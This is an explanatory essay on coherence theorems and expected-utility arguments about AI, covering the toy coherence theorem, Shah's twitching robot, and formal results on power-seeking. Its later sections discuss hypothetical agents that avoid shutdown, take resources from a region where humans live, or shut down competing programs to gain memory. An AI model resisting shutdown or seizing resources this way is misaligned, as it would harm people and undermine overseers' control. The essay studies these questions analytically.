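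One commenter objected that the post assumes much of what a coherence theorem should prove. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with preferences and derive a utility function, whereas the toy theorem starts with values for the final states. The commenter suggested that the post doesn't need money pumps because it skips the step where other arguments use them. The authors replied that they start with utility to describe an agent optimising some distant part of the world, and then ask what its policy must look like.

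The commenter has a point. Like Afriat's theorem, the toy theorem tests whether some utility function could explain a pattern of choices. It doesn't give an agent that fails the test a reason to change. If the robot, like Thornley's agents with preferential gaps, can't compare the three rooms, then no non-constant utility function fits its policy of staying put, but it has lost nothing by its own standards.

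Wentworth and Lorell argue that coherence is about revealed preferences, and that a system with some other kind of preferences usually has revealed ones too. Revealed preferences are enough to apply their test to the robot. But to say the robot is wasting an opportunity, we'd have to know that it strictly prefers one of the rooms.

### Paths that never merge

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment that the theorem excludes nothing if the agent always starts in the same place and the decision process is a tree. In a tree, paths branch but never meet again, so there is only one way to reach each final state.

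To see why, assign 1 to the final state that the policy reaches from the start and 0 to all the others. On the route to that state, the policy takes the agent there, which is optimal. Anywhere else, the agent can reach only final states worth 0, so every choice is optimal. Any policy is therefore optimal everywhere under values assigned this way. The authors agreed that this was technically correct.

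Another commenter used an example to work out why merging matters. A building has a front door and a side door, and from each you can go to Prize Room A or Prize Room B. A policy of going to A from the front door and B from the side door contains a reversal, so the two rooms must be equally good. The rooms are the only final states, so only constant values fit the policy.

Now suppose the state also records how you got there, which gives four final states instead of two. Going straight leads to A from the front door and to B from the side door, and you get 3 points for going straight. The same policy is now optimal for values that aren't constant. "A through the front door" and "A through the side door" are different states, so you never face the same choice twice. The commenter concluded that a policy can be inconsistent only if paths merge, and that paths never merge if every state records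 its history. The authors confirmed this.

The example came from a commenter who asked whether the theorem could cover an agent that cares about the state at some fixed earlier time as well as at the end. The reply was that it could, and that it could also cover rewards at several scattered times. But the theorem applies only to the stretches between rewards. For example, if the robot cares where it is at noon and at closing time, its moves during the afternoon still have to be consistent with some values for where it ends up.

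Byrnes also considers whether the real world is a tree. In physics, different pasts generally lead to different presents, at least in microscopic detail. One could therefore rewrite a preference never to lie as an absurdly complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. Byrnes considers this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, many different histories lead to the same result. If you care about what a historical ledger contains on that date, you can do whatever you like for 25 years and then hack into the ledger and change it. If nobody could alter the ledger, he would say that you really care about the course of events, not the distant future.

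The authors replied that their theorem assumes an agent that observes the entire state, which no real agent can do at the level of molecules. This is true, but it makes the theorem difficult to apply. If we describe the world in enough detail for the current state to determine the next one, paths may never merge. If we describe it more coarsely, paths merge, but the agent may no longer be in a fully observable Markov decision process. Some artificial settings, such as a Rubik's cube, avoid the problem. The solver can see the whole cube, each turn has only one possible result, and many sequences of turns lead to the same arrangement.

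### Policies that are nearly optimal

The theorem assumes perfectly optimal policies, but real agents make mistakes. Wentworth and Lorell say their result extends easily to policies that come within some small amount ε of the best available value. A reversal between A and B then implies that V[A] and V[B] differ by at most ε, instead of being equal.

These tolerances add up along a chain. Suppose eleven rooms form a ring with one-way doors and are worth 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, in that order. A robot with one move left stays put. This loses it 0.1 in every room except the best, where it loses nothing. Its policy is therefore within 0.1 of optimal from every room, even though the best room is worth 1 more than the worst. In general, if the arrows connect n final states, their values can differ by as much as (n − 1) × ε. If every room has an arrow to every other, as when the robot stays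 put in the first building, the values can differ by only ε.

It also matters whether the tolerance applies to each move or to the whole policy. With ten moves left, a robot that stays in the worst of the eleven rooms gives up 1 in total, since it could have walked to the best one. But moving once and then staying put would gain it only 0.1. The post mentions both a total error of ε and an error of ε per time step, without choosing between them.

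The approximate version needs a stronger condition than "not constant". If the values of the final states differ by no more than ε, every policy is within ε of optimal. To exclude any policy, the theorem has to assume that some final state is better than another by a definite amount, which must be larger for longer chains.

### Chance and hidden states

The proof assumes that every move has a certain result. Wentworth and Lorell say that adding chance to the moves is easy, but it makes reversals less informative. Suppose the parcel robot takes the stairs from the north lobby and the lift from the south lobby, when both are available from each and the stairs again work with probability 0.7. The reversal implies that

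0.7 × U(desk) + 0.3 × U(missing) = U(mail room)

This holds if all three outcomes are equally good, but also if they are worth 1, 0 and 0.7, so a single reversal no longer implies that any two final states have equal value. Suppose the robot also chooses differently in two other lobbies where the stairs succeed half the time. Then the mail room must also be worth 0.5 × U(desk) + 0.5 × U(missing). Both equations can hold only if the desk and a missing parcel have the same value, in which case the mail room has that value too. With three outcomes, two different equations of this kind are needed to leave only constant values, and each additional outcome requires one more.

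Uncertainty about the current state is a more serious problem, and Wentworth and Lorell write that it "completely destroys the proof". For example, the robot might be in either of two lobbies that look the same to it. Turning left leads to A from the north lobby and to B from the south lobby, and turning right does the opposite. If the robot always turns left, an observer who knows which lobby it is in will see a reversal, with the robot picking A over B in one and B over A in the other. But if the robot wants to reach A and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is in the north lobby, it should turn left, because that gets it to A with probability 0.6, compared with 0.4 for turning right. The reversal is due to the robot's ignorance and doesn't show that it values A and B equally.

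The proof assigns a value to each state and assumes that the agent picks the best one available, so it fails for an agent that doesn't know its state. Such an agent might also do things that make no sense for an agent that sees everything, such as marking the wall of a lobby to recognise the lobby later. Wentworth and Lorell would like a theorem for this case that also derives the agent's probabilities from its behaviour, as Savage's does.

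A standard technique is to treat the agent's probabilities as the state. The robot's state would then be "60% north lobby, 40% south lobby", which it does know. But this takes the agent's beliefs as given, when the hope was to derive them. It also makes merging rarer, because two paths merge only if they leave the agent with the same beliefs.

As of mid-2026, nobody seems to have published a version of the theorem for hidden states. In a later discussion, the authors' side still described more realistic theorems as work for others. People have mostly used the post as an illustration. One reviewer on the forum often cites it when explaining that an agent will try to avoid "shooting itself in the foot", and that what counts as doing so depends on the agent's goals and environment.

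### Other tests of whether a policy is coherent

Two academic works study similar questions but treat constant values differently. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies which sets of policies are exactly the optimal policies for some reward function. It proves that every such set corresponds to coherent preferences over what might happen next. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it can explain only the set of all policies. In the first building, staying put is optimal only if every room has the same reward, and then every other policy is optimal too. No reward for being in particular rooms therefore makes staying put the only optimal policy. This approach doesn't need a separate condition to exclude constant rewards, but it requires knowing every policy that an agent would find acceptable, not just the one it follows.

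Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, study agents made from models that predict actions. At each step, the agent takes the action the model predicts given that the goal is eventually achieved. They call the resulting policy incoherent if it doesn't take its own future choices into account.

In Karwowski and Douglas's example, a runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each trail later forks. On the ridge, one branch leads quickly to the finish and the other into a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead to the finish more slowly, which counts as a success with probability 3/4. If the original model picks every branch with equal probability, the ridge succeeds half the time, so the new policy takes the ridge with probability 0.4 and the forest with probability 0.6. But the new policy would never choose the chasm, so its probability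 of success on the ridge is 1, still against 3/4 in the forest. A policy that took this into account, with the same amount of randomness, would take the ridge with probability 4/7. Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining a model on its own actions reduces this kind of incoherence and increases the reward it gets.

Their incoherence measure starts with a known reward function, so it can't show that a policy fits no reasonable values. But constant rewards don't make every policy coherent. In the version where an agent's choices are noisy, a coherent agent with equal rewards chooses every action with equal probability. A robot that always stays put in the first building would then have an incoherence of ln 3, or about 1.1, per move.

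## Is it enough that values are not constant?

The toy theorem excludes policies only because it assumes that the agent values nothing but the final state. If an agent can also value its own actions, every policy is the best possible one under some non-constant utility function. A condition like Savage's P5 doesn't exclude these utility functions, so predicting behaviour from coherence requires further assumptions.

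### The twitching robot

In 2018 Shah used a robot that twitches at random to argue that coherence alone doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. His construction works for any policy. Let h be a history, meaning everything the robot has seen and done so far, and let a be its next action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The robot's total utility is the sum over all its actions.

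Suppose the parcel robot chooses between the lift and the stairs on ten mornings, following a list that someone made by tossing a coin. A value function gives one point for each morning on which the choice matches the list. The robot's own sequence scores 10, and each of the other 1,023 possible sequences scores 9 or less. A constant function made all 1,024 sequences equally good, but this one makes the robot's sequence strictly better than the rest.

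The same thing happens with any other policy. The policy earns 1 every time, whatever has happened before, and no action can earn more. So no other policy can get a higher total, and one that acts differently in even one situation it might reach gets less on average. If the policy randomises, you can assign 1 to every action it might take, though it is then only weakly optimal.

The function also assigns 1 to the policy's action in histories that never occur, so knowing what the robot would do from every starting point, as the toy theorem requires, doesn't help. P5 doesn't help either, since the robot strictly prefers a total of 10 to a total of 9.

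The construction needs a small change if a run can end early. Suppose the policy is to walk into an open lift shaft on the third day, which ends the run with 3 points. A robot that avoided the shaft would lose the third day's point but could earn seven more afterwards, for a total of 9, so the policy wouldn't be optimal. Giving the robot no points from its first departure from the policy onwards solves this, because avoiding the shaft then earns only 2. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed this out.

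Another commenter worried that a twitching robot might still be dangerous, because it would have to stay in working order to keep twitching. That would be true of an agent that wanted to twitch as much as possible, but Shah's robot is just a random number generator connected to motors. If it breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour rewards breaking down at that moment, so the robot has no reason to keep itself working.

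Shah's argument leaves open whether AI is dangerous. He expects people to build goal-directed systems, but for reasons to do with people and training rather than theorems. Shah imagines a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require little more than transitivity in such a world, and it would be strange if transitivity alone made a machine dangerous.

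When the outcomes are whole histories, even transitivity rules out no observable behaviour. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, gives the example of an agent that pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. Like Thornley's agent that keeps paying to swap flavours, it may be getting exactly what it wants. Grace similarly notes that an airline hasn't exploited you just because you flew to Paris and back.

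### Value only at a distance

Wentworth thinks the claim that every system maximises something misses the point of coherence. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* describes the question as whether a system maximises utility "over some specific stuff", which in the theorem is the final state. This excludes Shah's function, because it rewards every action along the way. The final state also mustn't contain a complete log of the agent's actions. If it did, a function of the final state could assign 1 to the right log and 0 to all others, and different sequences of actions would never lead to the same state.

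*Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth's earlier post, illustrates the restriction with a game. You have a whole number between 0 and 99 and ten turns to change it, and only the final number earns points. On each turn you choose one of four operations:

- Double the number if it is divisible by 5, otherwise leave it alone.
- Add 2.
- Subtract 1.
- Halve the number if it is even, otherwise multiply by 3 and add 1.

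From 23, you can get to 23, 25, 22 or 70. Suppose a program has worked out that on the next turn these numbers will be worth 4, 9, 6 and 7 points, assuming the best play from then on. Then 23 must be worth 9 points now, the highest of the four. If the program has stored 12, it has made a mistake somewhere, and you can tell without knowing how many points each final number earns.

But suppose having 23 on this turn also earned 3 points immediately. Then 12 would be correct, since 3 + 9 = 12. You can make any stored value correct this way, by setting the immediate reward to the stored value minus the best value available on the next turn.

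The post also considers two rules for ties. Under the first, an agent must choose at random between equally good options, so an agent that never randomises can't have a constant value function. Under the second, it may choose any of them, so constant values must be excluded separately. No values fit circular choices under the first rule, but equal values fit them under the second, as in the toy theorem. Shah's function has no ties when the policy is deterministic, so neither rule excludes it, and only the restriction to final outcomes does.

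Wentworth and Lorell compare coherence to the behaviour of electric fields. The right arrangement of charges can produce any field, but in a vacuum the field must satisfy certain equations, which you can check without knowing where the charges are. In this analogy, rewards are the charges, and coherence constrains what an agent does between rewards. An agent that violates this constraint can still be a maximiser, but Wentworth and Lorell conclude that it must be putting most of its effort into short-term objectives.

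This suggests a weaker condition, which allows rewards along the way as long as there are long stretches without them. By itself, this condition doesn't rule out any policy. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for following its policy at noon each Friday, whichever room it is in, and nothing at any other time. The function isn't constant, and there is a week between rewards. But the robot can earn the point from every room, so its moves during the week make no difference and any policy is optimal. The values can still be the same for every room at the end of each stretch. To constrain the robot's moves, you also have to assume that it would rather end each stretch in some rooms than others.

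A reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* asked what separates the far future from the near future. The reply gave a formula with one term for the final state and another for each step before it. "Far" therefore means that no reward comes in between, regardless of the number of years, and in practice someone has to decide which moments count.

The restriction also excludes goals that people actually have. Ngo imagines wanting to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world may never show whether you succeeded, because records of earlier readers can disappear or be false. Shah suggests the goal of playing a whole song, which you wouldn't achieve by playing only the last note while falsely believing you had played the rest. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of Bob, who is neither a pure long-term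 planner nor like a rock, because he wants to get out of debt but also wants to act with honour along the way.

These examples show that rationality doesn't require caring only about the final state. They don't refute the theorem, which can still apply to the part of Bob's behaviour that is only about the debt.

### Named resources

A second way to exclude Shah's function is to say in advance what counts as waste. In an exchange under *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a reviewer of the essay called it "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour maximises expected utility, arguing that the description fits every system only if you choose an uninteresting notion of resources and outcomes.

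Suppose that in the morning the parcel robot spends 3 units of battery charge on a shortcut that saves a minute. In the afternoon it turns down three shortcuts that would each save a minute for 1 unit. With the same charge, it could have saved three minutes instead of one. This is a mistake if the robot wants charge only for what the charge lets it do, and if a minute is worth the same at any time of day. If it enjoys using up charge in the morning, it has made no mistake.

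Often these assumptions are easy to make. The reviewer's example was *E. coli*, a bacterium that has to use limited resources efficiently as it swims looking for food. Coherence theorems should yield real predictions about it, and if those predictions turned out false, we would learn something about the bacterium or about natural selection.

Shah agreed that the theorems have content once someone has chosen a particular system and its resources. He objected to the abstract argument, which assumes only that the AI is intelligent. He also agreed that his slogan about all behaviour is misleading on its own, but said he couldn't find another way to make the point. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* accepts this explanation in a footnote, but attributes the same criticism to ignorance when most other people make it.

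A related proposal, from a commenter on Ngo's argument, restricts outcomes instead of resources. It treats two histories as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our world is likely to favour one over the other. Natural selection, markets and AI developers don't favour a robot that twitches left-right-left over one that twitches left-left-right, so any utility function over these outcomes must give both the same utility. The proposal is less arbitrary than a list of resources, but to use it you need to know which differences affect what such processes favour.

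### Functions simpler than the policy

Shah's utility function contains a complete copy of the policy, so you can't write it down until you know what the robot will do, and by then you don't need it. One might therefore accept only utility functions that are simpler than the policy they explain.

Ronny Fernandez defends a version of this idea in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepts that every object perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever it causes and 0 to everything else. But he argues that if it is a good idea for you to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you. For example, you can predict a lot about a strong chess program by assuming that it wants to win, even if you can't say which moves it will make. By contrast, it isn't useful to model a twitching robot as an agent that wants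 exactly those twitches.

On this view, whether something is goal-directed depends partly on the observer. A commenter in a later discussion suggested that a person might look like a utility maximiser to someone much less intelligent but not to a superintelligent AI. The commenter called an agent irrational to the extent that a good model of it needs exceptions. An example is a Go program that plays brilliantly except that it treats certain circular patterns of stones as unbeatable.

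Physical limits also exclude many of the policies that Shah's construction covers. If the robot has two actions each morning, then after 266 mornings there are 2²⁶⁶ possible histories, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. A machine couldn't store a separate, arbitrary choice for each one. The co-author who had noticed the problem with early endings argued on similar grounds that real AI systems won't be at this extreme. Shah replied that you could still build the twitching robot, because a random number generator doesn't need to store a choice for each history.

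A simplicity test is also hard to apply to simple policies. A robot that always picks the option labelled "A" has a very short policy, and the utility function "as many A's as possible" is about as short. Which one counts as simpler may depend on the programming language, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann. The constant function is simpler still, so a rule based only on length would allow it again. Fernandez's version does better because a constant function predicts nothing and so isn't a useful model.

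### Functions that only a capable agent could maximise

In September 2025 a LessWrong user asked, in *What do people mean when they say that something will become more...*, how smarter AI could be "closer" to maximising utility when almost anything already maximises some function. The only solution the user could see was to restrict the functions so that an agent can't fully maximise the best-fitting one until it becomes very capable. Winning at chess against strong opponents would qualify, but Shah's function wouldn't, because a random number generator maximises it perfectly without any ability.

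The LessWrong question rejects several other answers:

- Rational agents are better at making the world the way they want it. But what an agent "wants" is what we were trying to define.
- Their utility functions are simpler. But if you want your coins to be valuable and someone else wants theirs to be large, it doesn't seem to matter which goal is simpler.
- They satisfy more of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But there are only four, which doesn't leave much room for degrees.
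- They lose fewer resources. But one can always describe a loss as spending resources on something the agent prefers.

The user finds two restrictions more promising. The first requires preferences to be stable over time. If you want a red apple during odd hours and a green one during even hours, someone could charge you a cent for each swap and make 24 cents a day. Stability alone isn't enough, because a weak chess program can satisfy it as well as a strong one. Deep Blue, a chess computer from the 1990s, is much weaker than the modern program Stockfish, but each perfectly maximises a fixed table that lists its own move in every position.

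The second restriction requires preferences to withstand small disturbances. A robot that wanted to take the stairs when the lobby was at 20.01 degrees, but the lift when it was at 20.02 degrees, would often choose wrongly with an ordinary thermometer. One suggested justification for the restrictions is that agents whose preferences fail these tests will do badly in the real world or lose out to other agents.

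One commenter objected to requiring stability over time. They had cherries, plums and oranges at home and tended to choose whichever fruit they hadn't just eaten. They also took one train to work and another back, and didn't think the railway was exploiting them. Their preferences were for variety and for being in the right place at the right time.

The capability condition also excludes some reasonable goals. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees, so that goal doesn't require a capable agent. If we consider only goals that take great ability, it is true almost by definition that more capable agents will be better at maximising them, so the interesting claim is that AI systems will have such goals.

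Wentworth answered the question by pointing to the toy theorem. He agreed that this meant a reasonable utility function is about some future state of the world. He added that he usually thinks of goals as distant in space as well as time, though the theorem covers only time.

| Condition | What it excludes | What it assumes | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only final or distant states have value | Rewards for actions along the way | Nothing in between matters, and the final state has no log of actions | Wentworth and Lorell |
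| Long stretches without reward | Rewards at every step | Some states at the end of each stretch are better than others | Wentworth and Lorell, through the vacuum analogy |
| Utility depends on named resources | Enjoying waste for its own sake | Someone can list the resources, and the agent wants them only for their uses | The reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay |
| Outcomes differ only if some optimisation process cares | Wanting one exact series of twitches | Someone knows what such processes care about | A commenter on Ngo's argument |
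| The function is simpler than the policy | Functions that contain a copy of the policy | There is an agreed measure of simplicity or usefulness | Fernandez, in terms of useful models |
| Only a capable agent could maximise the function | Goals that a rock or a random twitcher achieves | Agents with other goals are unstable or lose out | The LessWrong question |

A constant function can satisfy the first, second and fourth conditions, so these need a nontriviality condition as well. A constant function fails the last condition because anything maximises it.

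### How much work does coherence do?

Ngo regards restrictions of this kind as claims about which goals will arise in practice. He notes that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, including preferences between options it will never face. Predictions about AI concern observed behaviour over time. Applying the axioms to that behaviour requires deciding what the preferences are about. Any observed behaviour is coherent if they are about whole histories, while some is incoherent if they are about states, but no theorem implies that preferences must be about states.

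He adds that indifference causes trouble even then, since an agent that doesn't care about any state can do anything. One could exclude agents that are indifferent too often, but he thinks this would make the definition subjective. A commenter replied that if you draw rewards at random from a continuous distribution, exact ties have probability 0. This is a less arbitrary reason to ignore ties, but it assumes the distribution is a reasonable guide to what AI systems will value. Ngo concludes that coherence arguments don't add much if you are arguing from facts about which goals to expect.

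Grace disagrees, for two reasons. First, Shah's argument is about logical possibility, but probability matters more here. A loaded die can still land on any face, but knowing that it is loaded should change your bets. Similarly, coherence could make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible.

Her second reason is that an agent whose behaviour looks coherent may be incoherent inside. She imagines an AI assistant that signs you up for a gym at $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for evenings only, when you could have had the whole day for $5. The assistant might have wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it wants you to have a good membership and to keep your money, and weighs these inconsistently from one decision to the next, it has a reason to change,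 and will behave differently once it does.

Grace compares two parked cars to show that inner preferences can be real. The couple in the first car are happy to sit there. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, their partner wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but you would expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

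The pressure to change could come from the agent itself, from the people who make it, or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace expects the resulting values to resemble the original ones. An agent that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen is likely to settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to end up wanting one exact series of trades, or to stop caring about balls. Since it no longer works against itself, it will also tend to get more of what it wants, much as a company achieves more if it doesn't keep switching between chief executives with different plans.

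She doesn't claim that this pressure is strong. Humans still have inconsistent preferences in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days isn't incoherent, so it has no internal reason to change. Its owner might have a reason to change it, though. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better.

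Shah replied to Grace that her argument works if you assume that the agent cares about things and that these things are probably simple. But by his definition, that already assumes the agent is goal-directed. Her argument does seem to start there, and Grace herself says that coherence may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences. Her argument still gives a reason to expect an agent with weak or conflicting goals to pursue them more consistently later, but it supports no prediction about a system without goals.

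Grace and Wentworth both defend coherence, but their arguments treat preferences differently. Grace's argument requires inner preferences that behaviour doesn't reveal, since otherwise an agent that looks coherent would have nothing to correct. Wentworth and Lorell say that coherence is about revealed preferences, and they get their result by limiting what the utility function can depend on. A commenter on their post thought this restriction made the theorem less frightening. Agents with such utility functions may well be dangerous, but the commenter asked what argument shows that a superintelligence would have one.

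The most direct answer comes from a more recent exchange about training under Shah's post. One commenter argued that reinforcement learning usually grades results, so it would remove any preference for going round in circles. The reply divided the argument for AI risk into two claims, that the agent cares about outcomes and that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will act dangerously. Facts about training can support the first claim, and the person replying strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But coherence can't establish that claim, and no proof rules out exceptions.

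### Preferences about actions

If people can choose what an AI's preferences are about, they may not want them to be only about distant outcomes. A later LessWrong post, which refers to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that utility functions over actions and histories are legitimate and could make AI safer. Shah constructed such a function as an objection, but the post uses the construction as a design for AI.

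The post starts with a trading program, A, that cares only about profit. A second program could get 1 point for doing what A would do and 0 for doing anything else. It would make exactly the same trades as A, so preferences about actions needn't make a program less competitive. If the second program instead got its point for making no trade whenever A would do something illegal, it would never choose an illegal trade. It would still maximise a utility function, and no exploiter could get it to violate its own preferences. Utility functions over histories could also include rules that require memory, such as never being the first to break an agreement.

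The rule works only as well as its definition of an illegal action. Suppose A plans to buy a large number of shares legally and then spread a false rumour to raise their price. The second program would copy the purchases but not spread the rumour, so it would be left with a large and risky holding that made sense only as part of the fraud.

The same post suggests limiting what an agent considers, as with a chess program that only ever submits legal moves. Such programs play far better than any human without trying to hack their opponents. A commenter under Shah's post had described how even this might go wrong. Chess programs use a lot of memory to search through possible moves. If the computer runs out, its operating system may shut down other programs, which leaves more memory for the search. Training could then reinforce a habit of searching very widely early in the game, because that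 leads to more wins later. The chess program would be shutting down programs that compete with it for memory, without representing them at all. The commenter acknowledged that this depends on the details of the software, and that the benefit might be too hard for the program to detect. A cap on memory would also prevent it.

Training agents to have preferences about actions has drawbacks. It is easier to measure a day's profit than to judge whether every trade was proper, and court rulings take much longer to arrive than market results. One option is to train an agent for profit first and then train a second one to imitate it except when it breaks a rule. Done simply, this doubles the amount of training. It also requires building the unrestricted agent, which could itself be dangerous if it were capable enough. Researchers have tried a different approach, MONA, which trains an agent on its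 immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of each action, without rewarding it for what happens later.

It is also unclear whether such preferences would last. The post compares two kinds of constraint that people live with. You might resent having to ask for permission at work and drop the habit as soon as you could, but you wouldn't want to lose your wish to be kind to your partner. An AI that could modify itself might treat a rule about its actions either way, and both attitudes are compatible with coherence. The author doesn't know how to check which attitude an AI has, and thinks that testing its behaviour won't be enough for very advanced systems.

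## What do nontrivial values imply about power seeking and shutdown?

Suppose an AI system cares about outcomes, so its values aren't constant. A common argument about AI risk is that such a system will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. In most formal work on this prediction, seeking power means keeping options open. Knowing that an agent's values aren't constant isn't enough to tell whether it has a reason to do that, because the answer depends on how its values are distributed over outcomes.

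### A dead end and a hub

The parcel robot comes to a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to a single room, where the robot would have to stay. The right branch leads to a hub, from which the robot can go to any of three other rooms and stay there. The robot's preferences depend only on which room it ends up in.

Suppose exactly one of the four rooms is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The robot should turn left if the good room is the dead end, and right to the hub otherwise. The hub is therefore strictly better in 3 cases out of 4.

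Now suppose exactly one room is bad and the other three are equally good. If the bad room is the dead end, the robot should turn right, toward the hub. If the bad room is beyond the hub, the robot can reach a good room by either branch. The hub is therefore strictly better in one of the four cases and ties with the dead end in the other three.

| Values of the four rooms | Hub strictly better | Tie | Dead end strictly better |
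|---|---|---|---|
| One good, three bad | 3 of 4 | none | 1 of 4 |
| Two good, two bad | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | none |
| Three good, one bad | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | none |
| All equal | none | always | none |

A robot with one bad room doesn't have constant values, but turning left is still optimal for it in three cases out of four. If walking to the hub also used a little battery charge that the robot would rather keep, turning left would be strictly better in those three cases. Options are valuable to an agent that wants something rare, but usually unnecessary for one that would be content with almost anything.

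The figures in the table also depend on every room being equally likely to be the good one. If the designers wanted the robot to park in the dead end, and there is a 90% chance that they made it the one good room, the hub is strictly better only 10% of the time.

### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of counting into theorems about Markov decision processes. They use the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of functions produced by swapping its rewards among all the states in every possible way. If we swap rewards among only the four final rooms, a function that gives 1 to one room and 0 to the others has an orbit of four functions, one for each room.

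Turning right is optimal for "most" reward functions, by their definition, if in every orbit at least as many functions make it strictly better than turning left as make it strictly worse. In the orbit with one good room, the count is 3 to 1 in favor of turning right. With one bad room, it is 1 to 0, and the rest are ties. A constant reward function stays the same under every permutation, so its orbit has only one member, and the count of 0 to 0 also satisfies the definition. The theorem is therefore true without a nontriviality condition, but it gives no reason to expect an agent with constant rewards to turn right.

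The proof pairs each reward function that favours left with one that favours right. If a function makes the dead end strictly better than everything beyond the hub, swapping the dead end's reward with that of one particular room beyond the hub gives a function that makes turning right strictly better. Different functions remain different after the swap, so the functions that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right. To show that the reverse tendency doesn't hold, it is enough to find one orbit in which more functions favour right than left.

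Turner and colleagues define a state's power as roughly the average reward, across a range of reward functions, that an agent could get from there by acting optimally. If the four rooms have independent random rewards between 0 and 1, the dead end is worth 1/2 on average and the hub is worth 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. If all four rooms shared a single random reward, both branches would be worth 1/2 on average, and the hub would offer no extra power.

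Moving to the state with more power isn't always optimal. In one of the paper's small environments, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the alternative leads to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. This can happen because power measures how well an agent would do on average across reward functions, so a few very good results can raise it, while the probability of being optimal depends on how often the action is best.

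The best-known result concerns shutdown, which the paper represents as a terminal state that the agent can never leave. If an agent maximises its long-run average reward and could settle in any of at least two other states, then for most reward functions, in the sense above, its optimal policies avoid the terminal state. In Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost on the left can reach only a "game over" screen by going left, but thousands of possible futures by going another way. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

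Shah, who constructed the twitching robot, also coauthored the paper. The two results are compatible because the robot's utility function rewards actions, whereas the theorems concern rewards for states. Shah and his coauthors caution that the theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that real designers don't choose reward functions at random. They don't claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

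### Indifference to part of the world

An agent can be indifferent to one part of the world and have strong preferences about the rest. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) studies such an agent in a world divided into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region. The agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same value to every state of that region.

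Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which destroys the bit, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose humans live in a region with two bits, both 1. The agent cares only about another region, which has two 0s, and it gets a point for each 1 there. Without touching the human region, it can burn one of its own 0s and turn the other into a 1, for 1 point. It can get 2 points only by burning both human bits, which destroys the human region and gives the agent enough energy to turn both of its 0s into 1s.

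More generally, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and resources from that region would let it do better elsewhere, then the agent takes some of those resources in every optimal plan. This assumes that taking the resources yields more than it uses, as a solar panel eventually produces more energy than it took to build.

Caring a little about the region may not protect it. Suppose the agent also gets 0.3 points for each 1 in the humans' region. Leaving the region alone is then worth 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 points, so the agent still prefers to burn both bits for 2. At 0.6 points for each 1, leaving the region alone is worth 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 points, and the humans are safe, but only because the agent happens to want the region as it already is. If the humans preferred 0s, the agent would have a reason to change their region or burn it.

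If the agent is indifferent to every region, no resource lets it do better anywhere, so the theorem doesn't apply. Such an agent might burn the human region, but it has no reason to. A weaker theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares does cover this agent. It shows that if an agent is indifferent to a region and can take resources there without lasting loss to an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan involves taking them. This doesn't help predict what a totally indifferent agent will do, because all its plans are optimal.

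In this highly simplified model, the agent can work out the best possible plan, it isn't part of the world it acts on, and extra resources never hinder it. Critics of the argument have focused on the ways extra resources can hinder an agent.

### Gallow's reply

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even if power or money would be valuable to have, it may not be rational to pursue. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Pursuing something can fail and has drawbacks, and what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants. An AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and collect resources first.

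Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires are likely to favour. He proves that if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. That alone doesn't refute the argument about power, since one set of desires could still be much more probable than the other. So he looks for actions that Sia would choose from *n* options with a probability above 1/*n*, which is a weak test.

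He finds that Sia's choices are biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping her current desires, and having more choices later. The last bias is why the robot prefers the hub. But he finds no bias towards survival, better cognition, new technology or more resources. For each of these, he thinks we should give no better than even odds that Sia's choices will promote it.

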